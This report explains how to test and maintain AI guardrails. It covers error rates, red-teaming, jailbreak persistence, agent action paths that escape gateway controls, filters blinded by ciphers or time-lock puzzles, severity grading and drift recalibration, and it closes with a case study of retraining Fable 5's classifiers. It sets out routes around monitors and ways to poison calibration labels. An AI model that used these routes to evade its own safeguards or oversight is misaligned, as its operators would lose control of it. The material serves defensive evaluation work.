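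The examples should include plain requests as well as disguised ones. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 summary of its testing, found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak, even in categories where they had safeguards. An operator needs 59 harmful examples, all caught, to show with 95% confidence that a guardrail misses at most 5% of harmful exchanges. Doing this for each of ten categories in five languages takes 2,950 examples, so most operators will have to save this precision for the worst harms.

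A good way to build the second set is to write a similar but harmless version of each harmful example. The pharmacy could pair "How much cough syrup do I need to get high?" with "How much cough syrup can I take for a bad cold?"

The share of harmful requests a guardrail refuses should be read alongside the share of benign requests it allows. In a SecureBio test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed only 95.3% of the benign requests, down from 99%, so wrongful refusals rose almost fivefold. These figures also include refusals by the base model. An operator can measure the guardrail's contribution by running the same examples through the base model alone, the guardrail alone and the two together.

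Translating the examples keeps their content the same, so any change in error rates mostly reflects the language. Native speakers should add examples of their own, because slang and street names for drugs translate badly. The test should also cover languages the product doesn't officially support. UK AISI warns that a more capable base model can be easier to attack if it understands a language or an encoding that a weaker monitoring model doesn't.

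A useful test for long conversations is to place the same harmful request at turn 2, turn 20 and turn 60. If the guardrail catches it only at turn 2, the earlier text is interfering with detection.

### Why accuracy and F1 mislead when harm is rare

Many benchmarks contain harmful and harmless examples in roughly equal numbers. The table compares two hypothetical guardrails on a benchmark like that and on a million exchanges, 100 of which are harmful.

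| | Guardrail A | Guardrail B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges caught | 95% | 88% |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | 5% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy on the balanced benchmark | 95% | 94% |
| F1 on the balanced benchmark | 95% | 93.6% |
| Harmful exchanges caught in a million | 95 | 88 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged in a million | 49,995 | 1,000 |
| F1 on the million exchanges | 0.4% | 14.8% |

Guardrail A scores better than B on both benchmark measures. In the product, it catches seven more harmful exchanges than B but wrongly flags about 49,000 more harmless ones. The benchmark doesn't show this because half its examples are harmful, so a 5% false-positive rate produces as many errors as a 5% miss rate.

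Measuring accuracy on real traffic doesn't solve the problem, because a guardrail that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate on the million exchanges, better than A or B. F1 on real traffic is more informative, but it still ignores how bad each mistake is. An operator should therefore report the miss rate and the false-positive rate separately, along with an estimate of the base rate.

### Running the guardrail in shadow mode

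Suppose the pharmacy runs its guardrail in shadow mode on 200,000 exchanges, and the guardrail flags 300 of them, or 0.15%. Staff read all 300 and find that 60 are harmful. The pharmacy now knows that about one flag in five is correct, and roughly how much work human review would take.

The operator still knows very little about what the guardrail misses. If staff also read 3,000 randomly chosen exchanges from the 199,700 it let through and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident that less than about 0.1% of the 199,700 are harmful. That could still be as many as 200 exchanges, so the guardrail might have caught anywhere from 23% to 100% of the harmful ones.

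Staff can learn more from the same amount of reading if they focus on exchanges that scored just below the threshold. If that band holds 2,000 exchanges and staff find ten harmful ones in the 1,000 they read, the guardrail probably missed about 20 in the band. This doesn't help find harmful exchanges that scored near zero, so shadow mode can't replace the labelled examples in the first step.

Users also behave differently in shadow mode because nothing gets blocked. They have no refused questions to rephrase, and attackers have no reason to look for a way around the guardrail, so the flag rate may change as soon as real blocking begins. Shadow mode also lets harmful replies through, so an operator that already has a guardrail should leave it on while testing the new one.

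### Checking that everything reaches a guardrail

An error rate describes only the exchanges that the guardrail scores. If a guardrail catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it reads, but a tenth of all harmful exchanges bypass it, the system catches 85.5% of the total. An attacker who finds the unguarded route can send all their harmful requests through it.

To check coverage, an operator can send uniquely labeled messages through every route into the product, such as the website, the phone app, file uploads, automatic retries and any fallback model. The operator can then compare the guardrail's log with a separate record of what the base model received and wrote, such as the model server's log. Every prompt and reply in that record should have a score in the guardrail's log. The separate record is needed because the guardrail's log has no entry for an exchange that never reached the guardrail.

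Coverage can also vary between a company's own interfaces. OpenAI monitors Astra for actions outside the user's instructions, but not in its Chat Completions interface, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests in another interface, the monitor can send an alert but can't link the requests into one conversation or pause the conversation automatically.

Agents are harder to cover because they can act in many ways besides an ordinary tool call. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths from a model's decision to an effect on the outside world. For example, an agent can call a tool over the network, open a network connection directly, start a background process or schedule a task for later. The paper also describes eight set-ups for controlling agents. These range from no control, through gateways and checks inside the agent's software, to monitoring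 in the operating system's kernel, the core program that manages files, processes and network connections.

The tool first examines a control's source code and predicts which of the 15 paths the control can check. It then runs 15 fixed actions through a real agent program, with no language model involved, so that every run is identical. A separate sensor in the kernel records what happened. By comparing this record with the control's own log, the tool classifies each action as checked, bypassed or prevented by something else, such as a blocked network connection. Before each run, the control has to refuse one forbidden action to prove it is on.

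A gateway that relays network tool calls could check only one of the 15 paths. Adding the agent program's own permission checks covered all seven tool calls in the test, but the other eight actions, including writing files and opening direct connections, took effect unchecked. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that five of the 15 paths escape every set-up outside the kernel, even one that combines several gateways with in-program checks.

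In principle, a control in the kernel can check 13 of the paths in every deployment. ActPlane, the real product tested, checked seven of the 15 actions, missing all seven tool calls and one direct network message. The permission checks had covered exactly those tool calls, so the two controls together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, though nobody tested them together. A kernel control also captures little of an action's meaning. It can detect that a program opened a file, but not which tool call or conversation led to it.

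The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the conclusions about the other 11 rest on analysis. An action counted as "checked" if a control evaluated it, even if the control made the wrong decision. The study doesn't measure whether guardrails read every prompt and reply. It is most useful as a warning to operators who put one gateway in front of an agent and assume everything passes through it. Toyoda and colleagues classify LiteLLM and AISIX as gateways of this kind in their basic set-up, based on the products' documentation.

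### Why a fixed test set overstates robustness

Testing a guardrail on a fixed set of attacks measures how well it handles past attacks. Once developers train on those attacks or adjust a threshold to stop them, the guardrail's score can improve without new attacks becoming any harder to carry out.

OpenAI's test of known jailbreaks illustrates the problem, although it covers only the base model, without the classifiers. Other models wrote the attacks specifically to beat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology attacks, and Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI sensibly took half the prompts from an attacking model it had kept out of training, but none of the attacks were tailored to Astra. The comparison therefore makes GPT-5.6 Sol look unusually weak and Astra unusually strong.

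Even a true refusal rate of 97.3% would not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 2.7% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so an operator should measure the success rate over repeated attempts directly. OpenAI does so in a second test, which counts the model as robust to *n* attempts only if all *n* fail.

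OpenAI also tested Astra together with its safeguards. Known jailbreaks worked no better than before, but a search for new ones found some that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI then added mitigations. In February 2026, UK AISI reported that automated attacks that adapt to the safeguards can produce universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

Old attacks are still worth keeping, because rerunning them after each change shows whether a fixed weakness has returned. To estimate robustness, an operator needs testers who can see how the guardrail responds and adapt their attacks. The operator should also give them more access than a real attacker would have, so that they can find weaknesses faster and identify which layer is at fault. For example, OpenAI gave UK AISI's testers its internal biology policy, the reasoning of its monitoring models and the ability to switch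 off some safeguards.

A failure to find jailbreaks is stronger evidence when red-teamers have tried harder. Four outside organisations found no jailbreak in Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, even though they could see which stage had blocked each attempt. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours they spent, but it estimates that one part of its own automated testing used 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class processors, excluding the attacking models. Figures like this, or the one serious vulnerability found in about 198,000 queries for Anthropic's newest classifiers, allow a rough comparison between tests. In a November 2026 case study of monitor evaluations, UK AISI found that the way testers select an attack can also undermine a claim that a monitor is reliable.

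### How long deployed safeguards hold out

UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and these jailbreaks extract answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. But the effort required has increased. In two tests of biological safeguards on systems released six months apart, the first system took an expert 10 minutes to jailbreak and the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

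More recent figures are of the same order. UK AISI's red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026). *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk by Xander Davies, who leads that team, gives a range of roughly 30 minutes to five hours for the latest models from different companies. These tests covered different harms and may have used different definitions of success, so they don't show whether safeguards improved between December 2025 and May 2026.

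Seven hours of expert work is a real obstacle to a curious amateur but a minor one to a determined group. An attack also takes that long only while the technique stays secret. The 10-minute jailbreak was fast because the red-teamer could use a publicly known weakness. The second test required finding a new one, and if the person who found it had published it, the next attacker might have needed only minutes.

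Protection is also very uneven. UK AISI usually found jailbreaks much more easily outside biology, the area where companies have invested the most. Using data from a public competition, it found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (*R*² = 0.097, meaning that ability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance). An operator therefore shouldn't expect a newer, more capable base model to be safer, or assume that a good result on biological weapons applies to fraud.

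### Why no guardrail can be perfect for every policy

Better testing and training can reduce a guardrail's errors, but for some policies they can never eliminate them. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove this for a base model that can produce any finite string of text. A policy is a set *B* of forbidden strings. A guard is a program that reads a prompt and an output and always reaches a verdict. The guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Their theorem, from November 2026, is that

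an exact guard exists if and only if *B* is decidable,

which means that some algorithm can determine, for any string, whether it belongs to *B*.

One direction of the proof is immediate. If such an algorithm exists, the guard can run it and block whatever it identifies as forbidden.

For the other direction, suppose that an exact guard exists. Then an algorithm can decide whether any string *w* is in the forbidden set *B*. The guard needs a prompt as well as an output, so the algorithm first tries every combination of prompt and random choices in order until the model produces *w*. This search always ends, because the model can produce every string. The algorithm then gives the guard that prompt and *w* and returns the guard's verdict, which is always correct. Therefore, if *B* is undecidable, no exact guard exists.

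Any guard for an undecidable policy must also make infinitely many errors. If it were wrong about only finitely many strings, a programmer could add a list of corrections and make it exact, which is impossible. A guard that blocks everything forbidden must therefore block infinitely many permitted outputs.

A ban on a fixed list of phrases is decidable, because a program can search the text for each one, but a ban on programs that would ever delete a user's files is undecidable. For any program *M* that has no outside effects, one can write a new program that runs *M* and then deletes the files. The new program deletes them exactly when *M* finishes, so a perfect guard could determine whether any given *M* finishes. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve.

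The theorem doesn't imply that guardrails make many mistakes in practice, because it is about the number of strings, and almost all of an infinite set of strings may never occur. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use and any error rate above zero, some guard blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted outputs less often than that rate. The guard passes a long, finite list of permitted outputs that covers nearly all use, and blocks everything else. But they also show that no general method can construct these lists for an undecidable policy.

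Real models also have a maximum output length, so the number of possible outputs is finite. An exact guard therefore exists in principle, even if nobody can find it or run it in practice.

A low average error rate also does not protect against someone who deliberately looks for the errors. If attackers account for a share *α* of uses, get a forbidden output past the guard with probability *σ*, and cause a loss of at least *λ* each time they succeed, the expected loss per use is at least *ασλ*. For example, if attackers account for one use in 10,000, succeed 5% of the time, and cause a loss of at least $1 million with each success, the expected loss is at least $5 per use, no matter how rarely the guard makes mistakes with other users.

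The theorem means that no guard can always predict from a program's text whether it will delete files, but a monitor that sees every action an agent takes can stop each deletion just before it happens. This enforces the ban exactly, provided the monitor really does see every action, which *guardscope* tests. Such monitoring doesn't help when the text itself is harmful, as with instructions that a person will follow elsewhere.

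Amer and colleagues recommend stating any requirement that depends on meaning or effects as a tolerated error rate for a specified kind of use and attacker. This is good advice even for operators whose policies are all decidable, because they can test whether a guardrail meets an error rate but not whether it is perfect.

### When the filter is weaker than the model

A guardrail also has to work quickly. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that read only the prompt and run significantly faster than the base model. It proves that for some models, no such filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones.

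The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a message that is quick to encode but takes a set amount of computation to decode, even with many computers working at once. Cryptographers have had a candidate design since 1996, but its security is unproven. If a harmful request is inside such a puzzle, a model with enough computing time can solve the puzzle and follow the request, but a faster filter runs out of time and cannot distinguish the prompt from any other.

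Ball and colleagues prove that such models exist, not that ChatGPT or Claude is one of them. They acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones, citing a 2016 attack on Ethereum that stole more than $60 million. That is a reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't make this particular weakness likely. A simpler version of this gap between guardrail and model is already common, since guardrails do badly on ciphers that a more capable base model can read.

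The result also applies only to filters without access to the base model's internals. A probe has that access, so the theorem leaves open whether one could work. Checking the reply also helps, because however well an attacker hides a request for forged-prescription instructions, the answer has to be readable to be useful, and a guardrail can recognise it. Ball and colleagues prove a second theorem about filters that read replies, but it concerns replies whose harm is hard to recognise, such as a complex business plan that quietly excludes certain customers.

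For an operator, the lesson is to avoid relying on a small prompt filter alone.

### Grading a bypass

Red-teaming produces a list of bypasses, and the operator has to decide which ones matter. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale uses four axes to grade jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

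| Axis | What it measures | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Output that matches or greatly speeds up an expert |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | One technique that works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack | The model does most of the work |
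| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | The technique is public or very easy to find |

The scores add up to a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the grading stops at CJS-0, however broad or public the jailbreak is. Reviewers can raise the provisional level but can't lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the technique becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

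Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the gain would have been large. If a jailbreak leads a model to find it today, the gain is zero, because every vulnerability scanner already detects it. By the same reasoning, the Fable 5 bypass that Amazon researchers reported would score low on capability gain, since weaker models found the same vulnerabilities.

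Grading a jailbreak by what attackers gain from it is sensible, because otherwise a company could spend weeks fixing one that produces only textbook material. But the grade depends on a judgement about what other tools can do, and a developer grading its own model has a reason to judge generously. An outside reviewer should be able to repeat the comparison with other tools, and each grade needs a date.

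Adding the scores is harder to justify. A narrow, secret technique that gives experts a dangerous new ability could score 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes. A technique that has slight effects and is hard to find, but not fully secret, could score 1 on all four axes, for the same total. Reviewers can raise the first technique's level, so the scale depends on their judgement in the cases that matter most.

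OpenAI grades jailbreaks somewhat differently. Its testers first determine how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocks, then measure how much it lowers the model's score on an exploit-development benchmark. Anthropic's scale counts output quality as part of capability gain, but a benchmark score is easier for others to check.

With small changes, the four axes also work outside cybersecurity. The pharmacy can ignore a trick that makes its assistant reveal the maximum dose printed on a medicine's leaflet, because the gain is zero. If a widely shared wording gets the assistant to give working instructions for altering many kinds of prescription, it scores on every axis, and the pharmacy needs to fix the weakness that day.

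## Keeping the guardrail accurate after launch

A guardrail's error rates can change after launch even if nobody edits it. Customers pick up new slang, attackers share new wordings, and developers replace base models. Changes like these, called drift, can make an old threshold wrong, so an operator has to keep measuring both kinds of error and correct the guardrail when either one rises.

### One round of upkeep

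Suppose the pharmacy's guardrail scores 400,000 exchanges in a month and flags 600. Staff label all 600 and find that 150 are harmful. As in shadow mode, they also label a random 1,000 of the 4,000 exchanges in the band just below the threshold, and find five harmful ones.

Each exchange in the sample stands for four in the band, so the five misses represent about 20. The guardrail caught 150 of roughly 170 harmful exchanges and missed about 12%. If staff forgot the weighting, they would count five misses out of 155 and report a miss rate of 3%. The false-positive rate is 450 out of almost 400,000, or 0.11%.

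The 12% is probably too low, because the band excludes harmful exchanges with very low scores. It is also based on a count of only five, so the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%, and a rise from 12% to 18% the next month would be weak evidence of a real change. The pharmacy can pool several months or label more of the band before it treats a change as real.

If the error rate is too high, staff move the threshold or retrain the guardrail. They test the new version on saved examples, then run it in shadow mode while the old version continues to block. Each labelled exchange from the month can go into the training data or the test set, but never both.

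After releasing a new version, the operator should keep the old one ready to restore, with its model, policy and thresholds stored together, because a score of 0.8 from one version may not mean the same as 0.8 from another. Switching back reopens any bypass that the new version had closed, so it suits a sudden rise in false positives better than a problem with missed harm.

### Moving the threshold or retraining

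Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Retraining can reduce both by making the guardrail better at separating harmful exchanges from harmless ones. The table shows a hypothetical guardrail whose scores for each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Harmless exchanges score 0 on average, and harmful ones score 3 before retraining and 4 afterwards.

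| Version | Harmful exchanges missed | Harmless exchanges flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold 2 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Original model, threshold 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Retrained model, threshold 2.5 | 6.7% | 0.6% |

Changing a threshold takes minutes and is easy to reverse, so it is the right tool in an emergency, or when the operator has changed its mind about how bad false positives and false negatives are. The operator can check whether a threshold change is enough by testing every threshold on freshly labelled examples. If none keeps both error rates within their limits, the guardrail needs retraining.

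Retraining can also make a guardrail worse at tasks it used to do well. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes a repair that takes fewer resources and leaves the guardrail's weights unchanged. Small probes read the guardrail's internal state and estimate the probability that its verdict is correct under the operator's policy. If that probability is below 50%, the system reverses the verdict. It uses one probe for "safe" verdicts, where the only possible error is missing harm, and another for "unsafe" verdicts, where the only possible error is blocking something harmless.

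Across three guardrails and two datasets, the probes caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful content the guardrails had let through. The share of harmless content the system blocked fell in three of the six combinations, and the changes ranged from a drop of 5.3 percentage points to a rise of 7. The method requires access to the guardrail's internals, so operators can use it with a guardrail they host, such as Llama Guard, but usually not with one they rent.

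### Detecting drift before the labels arrive

Labels take time to collect. Leong (2026) points out in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that a guardrail whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80% produces no error message, and that periodic checks may take days or weeks to find the problem.

The flag rate is a poor way to tell whether a guardrail has started missing harmful requests. Suppose 200 people a month start using a new wording that gets forgery instructions past the pharmacy's guardrail. The guardrail still flags about 600 exchanges a month, because it doesn't distinguish the new requests from ordinary traffic.

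Leong's monitor looks at the whole distribution of scores instead. It compares the most recent scores with a reference set from a normal period, using

*D* = max<sub>*s*</sub> |*F*<sub>recent</sub>(*s*) − *F*<sub>reference</sub>(*s*)|,

where *F*(*s*) is the share of exchanges that score *s* or lower. If 90% of the reference exchanges scored at most 0.2, but only 70% of the last hundred did, *D* is at least 0.2. The monitor raises an alarm when *D* passes a limit set on harmless traffic.

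The monitor detected the change in 86.8% of 800 test runs, not counting runs where it also raised an alarm on unchanged traffic. With a window of 100 prompts, it needed about 40 prompts on average to detect the change. But the test was easy, because each stream switched all at once from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. On more varied ordinary traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as common until Leong reset the limit. The monitor also detects changes in scores, not in accuracy, so a flu outbreak could trigger an alarm at the pharmacy, while a jailbreak whose scores look normal would not.

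Sandoval and Topcu use their probes for this purpose too. Their monitor counts how often the probes flag a verdict as possibly wrong, and uses the CUSUM method to add up the excess over the normal level. They tested it on traffic guarded by Llama Guard 3, adding ten categories of harm that the probes had not been trained on, one at a time and in growing amounts. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, but by then the new category typically made up 11.5% of traffic. The test therefore gives little evidence that the monitor would detect a harm that appears in one exchange in 10,000.

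After an alarm, the operator labels new examples and refits the probes. The repaired version goes live only if it catches about as much harm as before the drift and blocks about as little harmless content. Of 100 repairs, 79 passed this check within the labelling budget. The other 21 required fine-tuning the guardrail itself. In these tests, an automated judge, GPT-5 Nano, supplied the labels and nobody was trying to evade the monitor, so a real operator should expect more failures.

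A new base model causes a more predictable kind of drift. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) studied classifiers that read a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text. Artificially shifting the embeddings by only 1% to 2% made the classifiers' performance drop sharply, but they remained confident. A probe on the base model's activations could fail in the same way. The paper recommends retraining such classifiers with every model update, which is safer than waiting for a monitor to detect the drift.

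### Recalibrating automatically

An operator can also let software adjust the threshold as labels come in. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, give a simple rule:

*α*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *α*<sub>*t*</sub> + *γ*(*α* − err<sub>*t*</sub>).

For a guardrail, *α* is the operator's target miss rate. The working level *α*<sub>*t*</sub> sets the threshold so that the guardrail misses that share of a stored set of harmful examples. Each time staff confirm another harmful exchange, err<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 if the guardrail missed it and 0 if it caught it. The step size *γ* controls how far *α*<sub>*t*</sub> moves.

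Suppose the target is 10% and the step size is 0.005, the value that Gibbs and Candès used. The guardrail misses the first harmful exchange and catches the second:

*α*<sub>2</sub> = 0.10 + 0.005 × (0.10 − 1) = 0.0955

*α*<sub>3</sub> = 0.0955 + 0.005 × (0.10 − 0) = 0.0960.

With 1,000 stored examples, the threshold first lets through about 100. The miss makes the guardrail stricter, lowering that number to about 95, and the catch loosens it slightly, raising the number to about 96. Nine catches cancel out one miss, so the number let through stays steady when the guardrail misses one harmful exchange in ten.

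With a larger step, the threshold adapts faster but swings more. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) notes that results are highly sensitive to the step size. With a step of 0.005, a jailbreak that always worked would have to succeed 23 times in a row before the level fell below zero and the guardrail blocked everything.

The rule's main attraction is a guarantee that holds however the traffic changes. After *T* labels, the average miss rate differs from the target by at most

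(max{*α*<sub>1</sub>, 1 − *α*<sub>1</sub>} + *γ*) / (*Tγ*),

where *α*<sub>1</sub> is the starting level. With the numbers above, this is 181/*T*. The guarantee is therefore very weak for rare harms. It takes 18,100 confirmed harmful exchanges to bring the average within one percentage point of the target, and the pharmacy, which confirms about 155 a month, would need almost ten years. The rule usually does better than this worst case, but an average can also hide a bad week.

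### Where recalibration works and where it fails

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, June 2026) compared fixed and adaptive confidence thresholds, withholding a language model's answers when they scored below the threshold. The models extracted information, answered questions or classified text, and did not act as guardrails. Under gradual shift, the fixed threshold exceeded its risk limit in 15 of 25 settings and the adaptive one in 1.

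Both failed in 14 of 16 runs when the system moved to a new domain, such as from news articles to social media. None of the seven step sizes that Kotte tried helped. The models' average error on the new domains was between 40% and 84%, and the limit was 10%. If the average error is *μ* and the limit is *α*, the system has to withhold at least (*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*) of its answers to meet the limit. Even at the lowest average error, 40%, that is a third of its answers. In the few runs that met the limit, the system withheld nearly all of them.

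If a guardrail's scores don't separate a new attack from ordinary chat, no rule for moving the threshold can fix that.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, July 2026) is closer to guardrails because it covers attacks on agents. It looks at the separate parts of a tool call, such as an email's recipient and its body. Text from an untrusted web page may reasonably influence the body, but it should never change the recipient. The researchers gave each kind of field its own threshold and set a 2% limit on how often the system allowed a destination, such as a recipient or bank account, that an attacker had changed.

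| Method, as the detector's scores became noisier | Changed destinations allowed |
|---|---|
| One fixed threshold for all fields | 1.7%, rising to 5.7% |
| A fixed threshold for each kind of field | 0.5% to 1.0% |
| A threshold for each kind of field, recalibrated | 0.1% to 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from using a separate threshold for each type of harm. Recalibration helped too, but the fixed separate thresholds had already stayed within the limit. An operator who uses one threshold for everything should probably split it by type of harm before building an automatic updater.

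To achieve this safety, the method with separate thresholds interfered with 30.6% of harmless fields in the main comparison. In another test, attackers avoided leaving the exact text they wanted the agent to copy, and the detector became almost useless. Recalibration still kept the rate of changed destinations at 0.04%, but only by interfering with 84% of harmless fields. Rahman and colleagues also replayed recorded sessions, so the agents could not respond to a block as they would in live use.

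### Late, missing and dishonest labels

The adaptive rule assumes that the true label arrives immediately after each decision. If reviewers take three weeks, the threshold is based on attacks from at least three weeks ago. Leong tried to avoid the wait by recalibrating without new labels, giving more weight to old examples that resembled the new traffic. For three of the four classifiers tested, the software could distinguish old examples from new ones so easily that it gave every old example the minimum weight, which made the adjustment useless.

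Missing labels are worse than late ones. Operators mostly confirm harm that the guardrail caught, and nobody looks for the harm it missed, so the adaptive rule receives a long run of catches. Each catch raises the working level by 0.05 percentage points. After 150 catches, the level has risen from 10% to 17.5%, and the guardrail continues to get looser every month.

Kotte proves a related result for systems that learn whether an answer was correct only if they release it. If such a system releases any answers, some shift in the data can make it exceed its limit. A guardrail usually has the opposite problem, with labels for what it blocked but few for what it let through. In both cases the operator needs labels from both sides of the threshold, even if that means paying people to read thousands of harmless exchanges.

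Users can also submit false labels on purpose. If the system learns from users' complaints, an attacker with many accounts can gradually raise the threshold by reporting every blocked request for forgery instructions as a mistake. Someone who wants to disrupt the product can lower it by reporting harmless replies as dangerous. Rahman and colleagues assume that attackers can't alter the calibration data, but they can if it includes reports from a public "report a mistake" button.

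Operators can use reports from users to decide what reviewers read first. The reviewer's verdict, not the user's, should become the label, and no single account should supply many of the examples. An automatic updater also needs fixed limits on how far it can move the threshold. Small automatic adjustments are reasonable for spam or insults, but a person should approve every change to the threshold for help with weapons.

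### How Anthropic updated Fable 5's classifiers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with deliberately broad classifiers for biology and cybersecurity. In the month before, the company had doubled the number of people working on the cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

On June 12, after the Amazon researchers reported a bypass, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that it even covered Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised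 other AI companies to consider whether they need controls for assessing users' nationality.

The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a retrained classifier. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but produces more false positives on coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that within days some users were complaining about restricted coding tasks and blocked basic biology questions.

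The government justified the order on national security grounds. In a June 26 letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that negotiations had produced "significant progress" and that the company had committed to working on standards for security assessments. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models supports its view that the reported technique exposed only routine defensive work, but it doesn't show how far a variation of it might have reached. A government could reasonably want to know that first.

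Anthropic also says that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic says this judgement covered both the old and new safeguards, so it doesn't help much in judging how much the retraining improved them.

The views of independent security professionals are harder to find. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* relies on Anthropic's account and quotes none of them. The Amazon researchers evidently thought the bypass worth reporting. A classifier that flags more debugging is likely to give defenders in general even more refusals, on top of the high rates that Axios reported. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can report further bypasses, and began setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels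 around the clock.

*Fable's Return and Fallout* criticises the process more than the decision. It argues that companies need to know in advance what standard a model must meet, and that unpredictable interventions could delay releases and damage public trust.

On August 7, Anthropic released a biology classifier retrained on a constitution it had rewritten with comments from experts inside and outside the company. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, though requests about molecular design, virology and toxicology still fell back to Opus 5. Anthropic gives examples of why the boundary between harmful and legitimate research is hard to draw. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom.

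Both updates involved retraining, but the first increased false positives and the second greatly reduced them. Time may partly explain the difference. Anthropic had less than three weeks to fix the June bypass, and the quickest way to block a new technique is to flag everything that resembles it. The biology team had about two months and could work out which harmless requests to let through. An operator that has to rush out a fix should plan a second round of retraining to let harmless requests through again.

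### The missing figures on missed harm

The 99% figure applies to one technique. Anthropic published no overall miss rate for the old or new cybersecurity classifier, no result for reworded versions of the technique, and no figure for the increase in false positives. It also gave no miss rate for the biology classifiers, so press coverage such as *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) could repeat the 85% figure but could not compare it with a miss rate.

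Raising the threshold can produce a cut of that size without improving the classifier. In the hypothetical guardrail above, raising the original model's threshold from 2 to 2.7 would cut false positives by 85%, but misses would rise from 15.9% to 38%. Anthropic probably didn't just loosen its classifier, given its description of the new constitution and training data. It could settle the question without revealing its attacks by running both versions on the same unseen attacks and harmless requests, then publishing both error rates for each version.
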